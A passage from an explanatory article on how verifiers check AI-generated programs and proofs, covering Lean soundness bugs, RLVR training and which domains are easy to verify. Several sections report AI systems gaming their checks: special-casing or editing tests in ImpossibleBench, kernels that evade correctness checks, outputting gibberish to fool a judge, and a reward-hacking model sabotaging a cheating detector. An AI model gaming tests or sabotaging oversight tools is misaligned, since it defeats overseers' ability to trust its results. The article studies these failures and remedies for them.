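Each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard, and on hard tasks most programs that pass the verifier are wrong. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should stop after two attempts. In Iyengar's formula, more attempts don't lower the expected benefit, because a wrong answer counts as no worse than no answer.

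The best limit on the number of attempts varied a lot between models. For Code Llama and Cohere's Command models, the share of wrong programs rose slowly with more attempts, so many more attempts were worthwhile when errors did little harm. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier and the tasks were short, so the exact limits probably don't apply to current systems. The ceiling applies to any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers to the problem at hand.

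### Can several weak verifiers make a strong one?

A better verifier raises the limit on how well the combined system can perform. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, a system meant to combine 33 unreliable verifiers into a better one. Some are reward models, which are networks trained to score answers, and the rest are ordinary language models prompted to act as judges. Their accuracy varies widely, so a plain average gives the bad ones too much influence.

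Weaver weights each verdict by how informative it is. Suppose an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong. If verifier A accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, its approval raises the odds that the answer is right from 1:1 to 9:1. If verifier B, which accepts 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, also approves, it multiplies those odds by only 1.33, to 12:1.

Learning these rates would normally take many labeled answers. Weaver estimates them from how often the verifiers agree. If two verifiers make their mistakes independently, then

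P(both accept) = P(right) × a₁a₂ + P(wrong) × b₁b₂

where a₁ and a₂ are their chances of accepting a right answer, and b₁ and b₂ their chances of accepting a wrong one. The left side is easy to count without knowing which answers are right. Every pair of verifiers gives another equation of this kind, and Weaver looks for the rates that fit them all best. It needs labels for only about 1% of the questions, to estimate how many answers are right overall.

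Saad-Falcon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question in four sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. The table shows how often each method picked a correct answer.

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 68.4% |
| Average ten reward models equally | 69.1% |
| Take the most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

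Weaver closed about four fifths of the gap between taking the first answer and using a perfect verifier. But its estimates assume that verifiers make mistakes independently. If verifier B were a copy of verifier A, B's approval would add no information, yet the calculation would still raise the odds that the answer is correct from 9:1 to 81:1.

Language model judges do share mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking a majority vote over nine judgments instead of using one raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. Acceptance of wrong answers rose proportionally more, so the extra judgments brought no real gain. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same vote cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter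 and raised success by 4.8 percentage points when there were 64 candidates to choose from.

Iyengar also tested Weaver's combined score on a broader set of GPQA questions than Saad-Falcon and colleagues used, with answers from a slightly older Llama model. The top-scoring answer was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge. A mixture of weak verifiers can evidently work well on one set of questions and badly on a similar one.

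Iyengar recommends first making a small batch of attempts with known outcomes, then using them to decide how many candidates to draw, from which models, and how strictly to check them. Plans made this way came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. For example, filtering single attempts at real software issues through a language model judge cut success from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct fixes and there was no second attempt to use instead. The method still requires someone who knows the right answers for the initial batch.

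### How a search finds the gaps

These calculations treat the verifier's false-positive rate as fixed. This is reasonable when wrong candidates are ordinary mistakes, but not when something steers the candidates toward errors the verifier misses.

Selection can exploit a flaw in the verifier without any understanding of it. Suppose one program in 100,000 triggers a bug that makes the verifier give it an enormous score. A run of 1,000 programs has about a 1% chance of producing such a program, and a run of a million is almost certain to produce one. An evolutionary system will then rank that program first and build the next generation from it.

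Georgiev and colleagues ran into this problem with AlphaEvolve. Some of their tasks called for a function that satisfies a condition everywhere, such as never falling below zero. No program can test infinitely many points, so an evaluator may test only a grid, and AlphaEvolve sometimes found functions that met the condition at the grid points but broke it between them. For example, if the evaluator tests x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, the function cos(20πx) passes because it equals 1 at every tested point, even though it falls to −1 halfway between them.

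Simulated physics has the same weakness. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures that walked and swam, and he warned that evolution would find and exploit any bug that let energy leak into the simulated world, even a rounding error. A creature that moves by exploiting such a bug gets a high score in the simulator, but a robot built to the same design would not move.

Several cases involve kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips (GPUs). The usual goal is to make them fast, and a program can appear fast by skipping the work. *KernelBench v0.1*, Stanford Scaling Intelligence's updated benchmark for this task, lists common tricks, such as calling ready-made operations instead of writing the required GPU code. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer had made kernels 10 to 100 times faster. Sakana soon had to correct the announcement because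 the system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the correctness check.

Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a similar case from a year later, in which an agent combined three steps of a neural network into one GPU program and appeared to speed them up 104 times. The program was reading meaningless data, but it passed every check until the company added one for determinism (the same input should always produce the same output).

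### When the model reasons about its verifier

A language model that can see the tests can find a gap in them without making a million attempts. It can write a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, a trick known as special-casing.

*ImpossibleBench*, a 2025 benchmark, measures how often coding models take such shortcuts. It alters the unit tests of existing tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. A model can then pass only by putting the tests ahead of the instructions, for example by writing special cases for the tests or editing them. Leading models at the time often passed.

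A verifier's false-positive rate on accidental errors is a poor guide to how it will perform against a model that is trying to pass the verifier rather than solve the task. A test suite that catches 99% of accidental errors may accept almost every program written just to pass it. Models can also learn to write such programs during training if passing the verifier earns a reward.

Deliberate exploitation is also somewhat relevant to the skeptic argument, because to fool a verifier on purpose, a model has to predict how the verifier will respond to a program that nobody has run yet. That is a prediction about the consequences of an action, although the environment is small, exact and often open to inspection.

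### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Proof checkers are among the most reliable verifiers, but in July 2026 two of them accepted a faulty proof about the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, the sequence is 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

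On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof in Lean, produced with help from AI. It contained no `sorry`, the word that marks a missing step in a Lean proof, and Lean's official kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that the proof relied on two unrelated bugs.

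The bug in the official kernel affected how it checked definitions of new types of object. Some definitions have parameters that the objects themselves don't use. In certain nested definitions, the kernel dropped these parameters before checking them, so it could accept a nonsensical parameter. This was enough to prove a contradiction, which can then be used to prove any statement. Lean's normal front end would have caught the problem, but the code sent its definition straight to the kernel.

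Nanoda did check those parameters, but its old version failed to check a type's name in another kind of expression. The proof contained an expression that the old nanoda would accept, in a place that the official kernel did not check.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug in Lean. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later and released a corrected version the same day. Nanoda's bug had been fixed a week earlier, so a current copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof.

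Two checkers normally give much better protection than one against accidental errors. If each misses one faulty proof in 10,000, and their errors are independent, both will miss only one in 100 million. That calculation doesn't apply here because the proof was built to exploit flaws in both checkers at once. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Breitner hypothesizes that models had recently become strong enough to find bugs like the one in the official kernel. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same flaw as the official one because its developer had carried over that part of the design.

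AI tools also helped find other bugs that summer. Release notes of 22 July from Lean (2026) credit Patrick Hulin with finding one using GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect Comparator, a tool launched in June that exports a proof and rechecks it in a sandbox. The Collatz bug was more serious because, according to Lean (2026), it worked even against Comparator. The August release notes from Lean (2026) list one more soundness bug that affected Comparator's users unless they also ran an outside checker such as nanoda.

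The security company Trail of Bits found a different kind of problem while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a function for cutting up text that gave one result under Lean's logical definition and another when compiled. The mismatch yielded a contradiction, and from that a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault, because the proof relied on trusting the compiler. That trust appeared as an extra assumption in the list of axioms that Lean prints on request, where anyone who checked would have noticed it.

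None of these bugs were in Lean's logic, and the developers fixed them quickly. In October, de Moura announced a single command that exports a proof and checks it again inside a sandbox. A stricter setting adds four more kernels, including con-leche. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when its memory becomes corrupted, whereas the ordinary version might give a wrong answer without warning. Extra checking takes little time, since con-leche verifies all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads.

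### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Better kernels don't prevent valid proofs of statements that nobody meant to prove. Karazoupis (2026) deliberately built an example in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis wrote a version in Lean that looked right but used subtraction where it should have required two numbers to be equal.

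In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers never goes below 0, so 6 − 20 is 0. If a statement requires only that the sum of two primes minus the target be 0, then 3 and 3 satisfy it for every even target from 6 upward. The proof is trivial, and all six kernel checks accepted it. When Karazoupis checked the same claim with exact integers, 3 and 3 had the right sum for only one of 999,998 targets, the number 6.

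A written proof and its formal version can also differ. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's announced proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. This means roughly that some quantity in the flow becomes infinite within a finite time. The paper shows that the formal proof, in Lean, does not follow the written argument.

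This does not make the theorem false. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists a version of the blow-up result, with an outside force acting on the fluid, among the theorems that have a formal proof. If the formal statement is right, Lean's check establishes the theorem, regardless of the accompanying paper. But the check does not show that the written argument is valid, which matters to a reader who wants to learn from it why the theorem is true or to reuse one of its steps.

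Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. This rules out a perfect automatic translator, but it does not show how often a good one would mistranslate an ordinary paper, which matters more to anyone deciding whether to rely on one.

Proofs that haven't been formally checked can contain mistakes that a proof checker routinely catches, such as sign errors. According to Xena, about 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with Lean code, and OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers without it because of a sign error.

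### Which remedies catch which flaws?

No single remedy would have caught all of these errors.

| Flaw | What catches it | What misses it |
|---|---|---|
| A program that special-cases the visible tests | Hidden tests | More runs of the same tests |
| A function that breaks a condition between grid points | Exact bounds over whole intervals | A second program that tests the same grid |
| Code that interferes with its own evaluation | Isolated execution | Hidden tests run in the same process |
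| The Collatz disproof | An up-to-date independent kernel | Comparator, an outdated kernel, or one with the same design |
| The misstated Goldbach conjecture | Human review, or trying the statement on examples | All six kernel checks |

Hidden tests make a large difference when the proposer is weak. Suppose 1% of a proposer's programs are right, and the visible tests accept 1% of the wrong ones. If hidden tests reject nine tenths of the wrong programs that pass the visible tests, the false-positive rate falls to 0.1%, and the share of accepted programs that are right rises from 50% to 91%. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests also reduced cheating to almost nothing.

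Hidden tests help less if the system learns its results on them and tries again, because it is then searching for programs that pass those tests too. Stroebl and colleagues point out that they would have missed the gaps they found if they had used the original tests both to choose the programs and to grade them.

Exact arithmetic helps when a candidate exploits rounding. Rounded calculations often allow a small tolerance, and an optimizer may use all of it, for example by letting circles in a packing problem overlap slightly. Calculating with whole numbers and fractions removes the need for a tolerance. When a candidate exploits the spacing of a grid, a program can compute a guaranteed bound for conditions that must hold everywhere. If a function's slope is never steeper than L and the grid points are h apart, then between two neighboring points it can fall at most Lh/2 below the lower of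 their two values. For cos(20πx), L is about 63 and h is 0.1, so the bound allows that the function could fall about 3.1 below its value of 1 at the grid points. The evaluator therefore could not certify that the function stays above zero and would need a finer grid, which would expose the dips.

Isolated execution prevents a candidate from accessing the verifier's memory, files and tests. It would have blocked the kind of interference Sakana described, and it made the 22 July bug harmless for Comparator users. It doesn't help when the candidate is an ordinary input that the verifier misinterprets, as in the Collatz case.

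A second, independent verifier protects against bugs that only one of the two has, but it needs its own code, its own tests and regular updates. Several language model judges trained on similar text provide fewer independent checks than there are judges. If two verifiers use the same wrong specification, they will agree on the wrong answer.

So people have to check the specification, which they can do by reading it line by line and by trying it on cases where they already know the answer. In Karazoupis's experiment, numerical evaluations exposed the false Goldbach statement at 20, since 3 + 3 is not 20. The effort depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, not on the length of the proof, which is why volunteers could certify the Riemann proof within a day. The proof that a single case complies with a company's refund policy is much shorter, but the policy has far more rules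 and exceptions for a reviewer to get wrong.

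## Can a verifier's feedback be trained into the language model?

In most of the systems described so far, the verifier corrects individual answers but the language model never changes, so a mistake it makes on one Blocksworld problem is just as likely on the next. Developers can also train the model on the verifier's feedback, so that its first attempts improve and it does some of the work that used to require an outside search or check. This training doesn't guarantee that the model's answers are correct, as a verifier can, and the model may also learn the verifier's errors.

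### Rewarding answers that beat the group

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR):

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A verifier scores each answer, typically 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program compares each score with the group's average.
4. It adjusts the model so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it become less likely.

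In a common version called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the size of the push for answer i is its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where rᵢ is the answer's reward. Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, but 6 numbers are on both lists, so the answer is 47. The model writes four answers:

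| Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 53 (counts the multiples of 15 twice) | 0 | −0.58 |
| 47 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 53 (same mistake) | 0 | −0.58 |
| 46 (arithmetic slip) | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The update makes the whole second answer more likely, including its reasoning, although the verifier checked only the final number. If two of the four answers had been right, the advantages would have been +1 and −1, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. If all four had been wrong, every advantage would have been zero. The model therefore has to solve a problem at least occasionally before it can learn from that problem directly.

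### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek described a large training run of this kind in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains that mathematics and code suit the method because their answers can be checked, whereas people disagree about what makes a chatbot's reply pleasant to read.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a model that had only learned to predict text. A program rewarded mathematical answers that matched known solutions, code that passed test cases, and responses that put the reasoning and the answer in the right format. Each training step used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, so the full run of 10,400 steps used about 5.3 million answers. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

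Although nobody showed the model how to reason, its answers grew longer during training, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches. An intermediate version stopped in the middle of an equation, wrote "wait", and went back over its steps. GPT-4 had often rejected its own correct answers when researchers asked it to criticize them. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) discourages that habit, because it rewards self-criticism only if the final answer is right. This is one way an external check can become partly internal to the model.

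DeepSeek avoided using neural networks to score the reasoning because it had found that models learn to exploit such scorers in large-scale training. It used neural scorers to make the final DeepSeek-R1 more helpful and harmless, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because more steps could lead to the same exploitation.

### How AlphaProof learned from Lean

AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that proved the routine parts of the Erdős problem, learned from a much stricter verifier. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with 3 billion parameters that reads what remains to be proved, suggests next steps, and estimates how many more steps the proof will need. A search program tries the suggestions in Lean and uses the estimates to decide where to search next.

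AlphaProof's network first learned from code, mathematical text, and about 300,000 proof steps that people had written for Mathlib. It then needed far more problems than people had formalized, so a version of Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were wrong, but even those were valid exercises, because AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement as written and Lean checked the result. The network trained on every proof and disproof it found, but not on failed attempts.

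Training replaced part of the search. The final version could solve about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems with 300 search simulations, which earlier versions could not match even with vastly more simulations.

AlphaProof can also continue training while it works on a single hard problem. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, including simpler cases, generalizations and possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof trains on these and the original until it finds a proof or runs out of computing time. The table shows how many problems it solved, with computing time measured on one of Google's TPU chips.

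| Average computing time per problem | Past IMO problems (no geometry) | Putnam problems (undergraduate competition) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 days of practice on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 days of practice on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems after two to three days of training on each. The training ran on many chips at once, so it used far more computing than two to three days on a single chip would.

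### Learning what actions do

AlphaProof learned which steps tend to lead to a proof, but it did not need to predict what each step would do, because Lean computed that. More generally, RLVR rewards a model for actions that work, whether or not it can predict their effects. Suppose a driver's only feedback is a reward for stopping in time. The driver might learn to brake early whenever the road is white, without learning that braking hard on snow causes a skid. If a film director then asked for a skid, the driver would not know to brake hard, as someone who could predict skids would.

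A more direct way to teach prediction is to train the model on records of what happened after each action. Meta's Code World Model, which *CWM* (2025) introduces, learned from more than 120 million Python functions that Meta had run while recording the variables after each line. Take this program, which adds up a list of prices:

```
def total(prices):
    s = 0
    for p in prices:
        s = s + p
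    return s
```

If the prices are 3 and 4, the model learns to predict a record like this:

| Line that runs | Variables afterwards |
|---|---|
| s = 0 | s is 0 |
| for p in prices | s is 0, p is 3 |
| s = s + p | s is 3, p is 3 |
| for p in prices | s is 3, p is 4 |
| s = s + p | s is 7, p is 4 |
| return s | The function returns 7 |

This matches LeCun's "state, action, next state", with a line of code as the action. Meta also trained the model on 3 million records of agents working on software, from which it learned to predict how the computer would respond to commands and edits. Unlike AlphaProof's developers, Meta kept the failed attempts, because the model can also learn what a command does from seeing it break a program.

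The model predicted between 96% and 97% of the intermediate states exactly. Meta trained smaller models on different mixtures of data to see what each kind contributed. All the models in the table below also trained on records of past code changes on GitHub.

| Training data | Predicts a program's output | Fixes real software issues |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes only | 44.6% | 18.6% |
| With execution records | 73.9% | 18.4% |
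| With execution and agent records | 74.5% | 22.1% |

Training on execution records made the model much better at predicting what a program would output, but no better at fixing software. The ability to predict what each line does evidently wasn't enough to find the right change in a large project. Training on records of agents at work did help with fixing software, perhaps because those records show what happens after the kinds of action the task requires.

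Later work extends the idea to debugging and to settings beyond Python. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) trains models to predict what happens when a programmer steps through a program or jumps to a chosen line. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) covers seven settings, including command lines, websites and Android phones, with more than 10 million recorded interactions. It uses the trained model as a simulator in which other agents can practice, and reports that learning to predict these settings also improves a model's performance as an agent on seven benchmarks.

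Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, tested most directly whether prediction adds anything to reward. When an agent practices, each action produces both a reward and a new observation, such as "the drawer is locked". Ordinary RLVR learns from the reward and does not train the model to predict the observation. Their method trains on both at once:

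total loss = reward loss + λ × prediction loss

where λ is 1 minus the share of the maximum reward that the agent currently earns. An agent that earns 20% of the maximum puts a weight of 0.8 on prediction, and one that earns 90% puts a weight of 0.1 on it. The method also ignores most of the unpredictable detail, such as random product names, much as LeCun wants a world model to ignore the leaves on a tree.

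With the same practice runs and GRPO as the base method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 70.0% to 77.9% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text, and from 60.6% to 68.6% on an online shopping test. A 7-billion-parameter model improved less on ALFWorld, from 77.6% to 80.6%, and gained only one point with a stronger base method. So reward alone had not taught these models everything useful about how their environments respond, but the gains were smaller where reward training already worked well.

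### New abilities or better guesses?

Kambhampati doubts that fine-tuning a model on solved planning problems teaches it to plan. He thinks it turns planning into retrieval from memory, much as people turn slow deliberation into habit with practice. He was writing in 2024 about training on given solutions, but the argument also applies to RLVR. If a model finds a solution by trying many answers and training then makes that answer more likely, the search happened during training and the model only has to recall the result.

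This account fits part of the evidence. AlphaProof needed less search because its network had learned from the results of earlier searches. But simple recall can't explain why it solved new problems, or why recent models find long plans even when every name is disguised. Reasoning models also still do some of the search when they answer, writing thousands of words in which they try an approach, reject it and start again.

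A related dispute concerns coverage, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them when both had many. That would mean RLVR had mainly made the model's existing solutions more likely. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, reproduced the pattern with Qwen2.5-7B on olympiad-level mathematics:

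| Attempts | Base model | After RLVR | After RLVR with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 29.0% |
| 4 | 22.4% | 36.8% | 42.9% |
| 16 | 39.2% | 49.6% | 58.0% |
| 64 | 57.8% | 60.8% | 67.9% |
| 256 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 73.0% |

The drop at 256 attempts is small, about as large as the variation between training runs, and coverage rose slightly on an easier benchmark. But the average obscures a large loss on problems that the base model solved in fewer than 10% of attempts. In a separate test, coverage on these problems fell by 39 percentage points.

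Zhou's explanation follows from the advantage formula. If the model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, a group of eight answers contains no correct one 92% of the time, so the problem usually gives no signal. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the same network and can make the rare solution even rarer. Zhou's remedy, the protection in the last column, is to sample eight answers to each problem from the base model. If all eight are wrong, training keeps the model close to its original behavior on that problem instead of rewarding or penalizing its answers. This preserved rare solutions, but neither version made real progress on problems the base model couldn't solve.

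Other results show that training can go further. AlphaProof's final version reached a success rate that earlier versions couldn't match even with much more search. *ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia, reports that a small model trained for much longer than usual on a wide range of tasks solved some that the base model had failed in every attempt. AlphaProof's result fits Zhou's account, because its tree search can find proofs that the network would hardly ever write by itself, and the network then learns from them. Whether RLVR expands what a model can do seems to depend on whether training finds new solutions for the model to learn from.

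A system that makes one attempt at a problem clearly benefits from RLVR, but a hybrid system that makes hundreds of attempts and uses a verifier to pick the best may gain little, and may no longer produce the rare solution it needs.

### What would show that the model has learned a world model?

Coverage can't settle that question. A model could solve new problems because it learned a better rule for choosing actions, like the driver who brakes on white roads. It could also learn a lot about consequences without solving anything new, like the models trained on execution records, whose success at fixing software stayed the same.

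A better test would separate prediction from choice. Researchers could ask the model to predict the effects of actions that had never earned a reward, or keep the environment the same and change the goal. They could also change one rule, as the Harvard and MIT team did when it closed 1% of New York's streets, and see whether the model's plans changed accordingly. Or they could apply the method of Richens and colleagues before and after RLVR. If training had improved the model's world model, the probabilities inferred from its choices should move closer to the true ones.

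The closest existing test is in *Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026), which examines Meta's model. In one task, the model had to track the values of five variables as a program repeatedly shuffled them. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 shuffles, mainly because it miscopied the next command, which made every later state wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct commands, the model was still 90% accurate after 128 shuffles, so it had learned how these commands change the state.

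The learned model also made errors that an ordinary Python interpreter doesn't make. It got every test right when it applied five functions in a row to numbers, lists and other simple data, though there were only ten tests of each kind. With text, it was right about 95% of the time on single functions but only 25% of the time on chains of five. If errors had been independent, it would have been right on about 79% of those chains. Rahmani blames the way language models split text into tokens, since the same characters can become different tokens after each change.

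After reinforcement learning, Meta's model also got better at predicting program outputs when it reasoned in ordinary language. Its accuracy rose from 83.3% to 94.3%, while its accuracy with line-by-line records barely changed (from 87.3% to 87.7%). The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but it suggests that a model can get better at predicting consequences when this helps it earn rewards.

### Training on a flawed verifier

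A verifier's mistake affects only one answer when the verifier is used just to filter answers, but in training it changes the model. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) studied the programs that check mathematical answers in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). These programs almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected 14% of right ones, often because of the format. For example, a program might not recognize that 180 minutes equals 3 hours.

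Suppose two of the four answers in the earlier example had been right, but the verifier rejected one because it spelled out the number as "forty-seven". The rejected answer gets an advantage of −0.58 instead of +1, so training pushes the model away from correct reasoning. Huang and colleagues found that verifiers wrongly rejected answers more often with stronger models, which solve problems whose answers have more complicated forms.

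They then had a small language model recheck the answers that the program had rejected, which raised the trained model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3%. Next they fine-tuned the small model to be a better judge. It became more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but after about 450 rounds of training with it, the rewards rose suddenly while the true quality of the answers fell. The model in training had learned to output a single opening brace, "{", or a long stretch of gibberish, which the judge accepted.

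Even a rare trick will turn up among millions of answers, as in evolutionary search, and training then reinforces it. The original judge was also vulnerable, accepting 24% of wrong answers made up of empty symbols, although the model in training never exploited this. A judge that gave its verdict without first writing out its reasoning was much harder to fool, and there was no sign of cheating when it was used in training.

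Learning to cheat can also affect behavior outside the task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those tricks worked. One trick was to end the program early so that the tests appeared to pass. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. If the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated, but the wider misbehavior largely disappeared. The harm therefore seems to come partly from what the model learns about its own conduct. Because the researchers chose tasks they knew to be exploitable,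 the study doesn't show how often this happens.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, warned in November 2026 that training rewards models for scoring well, not for being helpful, and that they are learning to game the grading. The experiments by Huang and colleagues and by Anthropic support the mechanism he describes.

### What is lost without the verifier

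A trained model can work without its verifier, which makes it faster and cheaper to run, but then nothing guarantees that any particular answer is right. RLVR raises the average reward on the training problems, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero still got more than one in five AIME problems wrong, with no verifier to flag the wrong answers. Checking its own work helps, but the same network produces both the answer and the check, so both may contain the same mistakes.

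Some other guarantees also disappear. A constraint solver can prove that a trip is impossible, and a planner with enough time and memory will find a plan if one exists. A model trained on their results can only predict whether a solution exists. The model is also harder to correct than an external verifier. If an airline changes its refund policy, a programmer can edit the rule in the verifier, and the change applies to the next request. A model trained on the old policy may need new training, and nobody can read its parameters to confirm that the old rule is gone.

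AlphaProof avoids these losses because it never stops using Lean. Training improved its guesses, and practice on variants improved them further, but every finished proof still had to pass Lean's kernel. If training had made the network's guesses worse, AlphaProof would have found fewer proofs, but the kernel would still have rejected the faulty ones.

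## Which domains have cheap, sound verifiers, and do the dangerous ones?

AlphaProof can keep using Lean because mathematics suits a verifier unusually well. Most fields fall short of it somewhere. Five questions help to show how well a generate-and-test loop would work in a given domain:

1. Is success precisely specified? Two people can easily agree on whether an input crashes a program, but not on whether a research idea is promising.
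2. Is the verifier sound? A spelling checker is not, since it accepts "form" where the writer meant "from".
3. What does a check cost? A crash test is over in a fraction of a second, but it destroys a car.
4. How long does a check take? Tasting the fruit of a new apple variety costs almost nothing, but the tree needs years to bear any.
5. Can anyone undo a failed attempt? A chess program can take back a move it tried in its own search, but a surgeon can't take back a cut.

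Slow checks alone can make a search impractical. A search that needs 3,000 attempts takes 50 minutes if each check takes a second, but 58 years if each takes a week and only one can run at a time. A hundred laboratories working in parallel could finish in about seven months, but someone would still have to pay for 3,000 experiments.

### Does ease of checking predict what AI will master?

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A Sudoku takes many trials to solve but little time to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. For some tasks, checking a proposed solution is much harder than coming up with one. Anyone can suggest a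 diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a solution can be checked in seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result of a check closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked by score instead of only passing or failing. AlphaEvolve depends on this ranking. People can also make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or a good set of tests in advance.

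Wei's list leaves out whether a failure can do lasting damage. In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, comes closer to addressing this by asking whether an AI can practice a task. It can if the environment lets it start again, allows many attempts, and rewards good ones automatically. He expects AI to improve more slowly at tasks without these features, because progress on them depends on imitation or on skills that carry over from other training.

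Wei's main evidence is that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years were easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei notes, a benchmark that was hard to check would have struggled to become popular, so there are few hard-to-check benchmarks to compare with. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 support his claim better, since they solved problems that nobody had chosen for being within reach of AI.

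He may also underestimate how much a quick check can miss. One of his examples is a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to build but a layperson can quickly confirm is working. A layperson would notice if photos failed to load, but probably not if the site exposed private messages to strangers.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how much checking helps on different kinds of question. They had language models judge answers from 37 models on nine benchmarks, and calculated

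verifier gain = P(correct | accepted) − P(correct)

If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and 75% of the answers that the verifier accepts are correct, keeping only the accepted answers gives a gain of 15 percentage points. Gains were larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than for common-sense questions and questions about natural or social science. A model can check a Sudoku by looking for repeated numbers, even if it couldn't solve the puzzle itself. But a model that doesn't know when two countries signed a treaty can't tell whether another model's date is right.

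Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when the verifier came from a different model family, because models tend to accept mistakes that resemble their own reasoning. All the verifiers in this study were language models, so none was sound. On factual questions, a reliable database might help much more than a second model.

### The domains compared

The table applies the five questions to mathematics, robotics and the areas where people most often fear harm from AI. The ratings are rough judgments, and every domain contains easier and harder tasks.

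| Task | Precise success? | Sound verifier? | Cost of a check | Time for a check | Can one undo a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a formal theorem | Yes | Yes, apart from rare bugs | Very low | Seconds to minutes | Yes |
| Handling objects with a robot | Usually | On the real robot, not in simulation | Moderate | Seconds to minutes | Usually |
| Finding a software flaw | Often | Yes, if the flaw causes a visible failure | Low | Seconds to hours | Yes, on a test copy |
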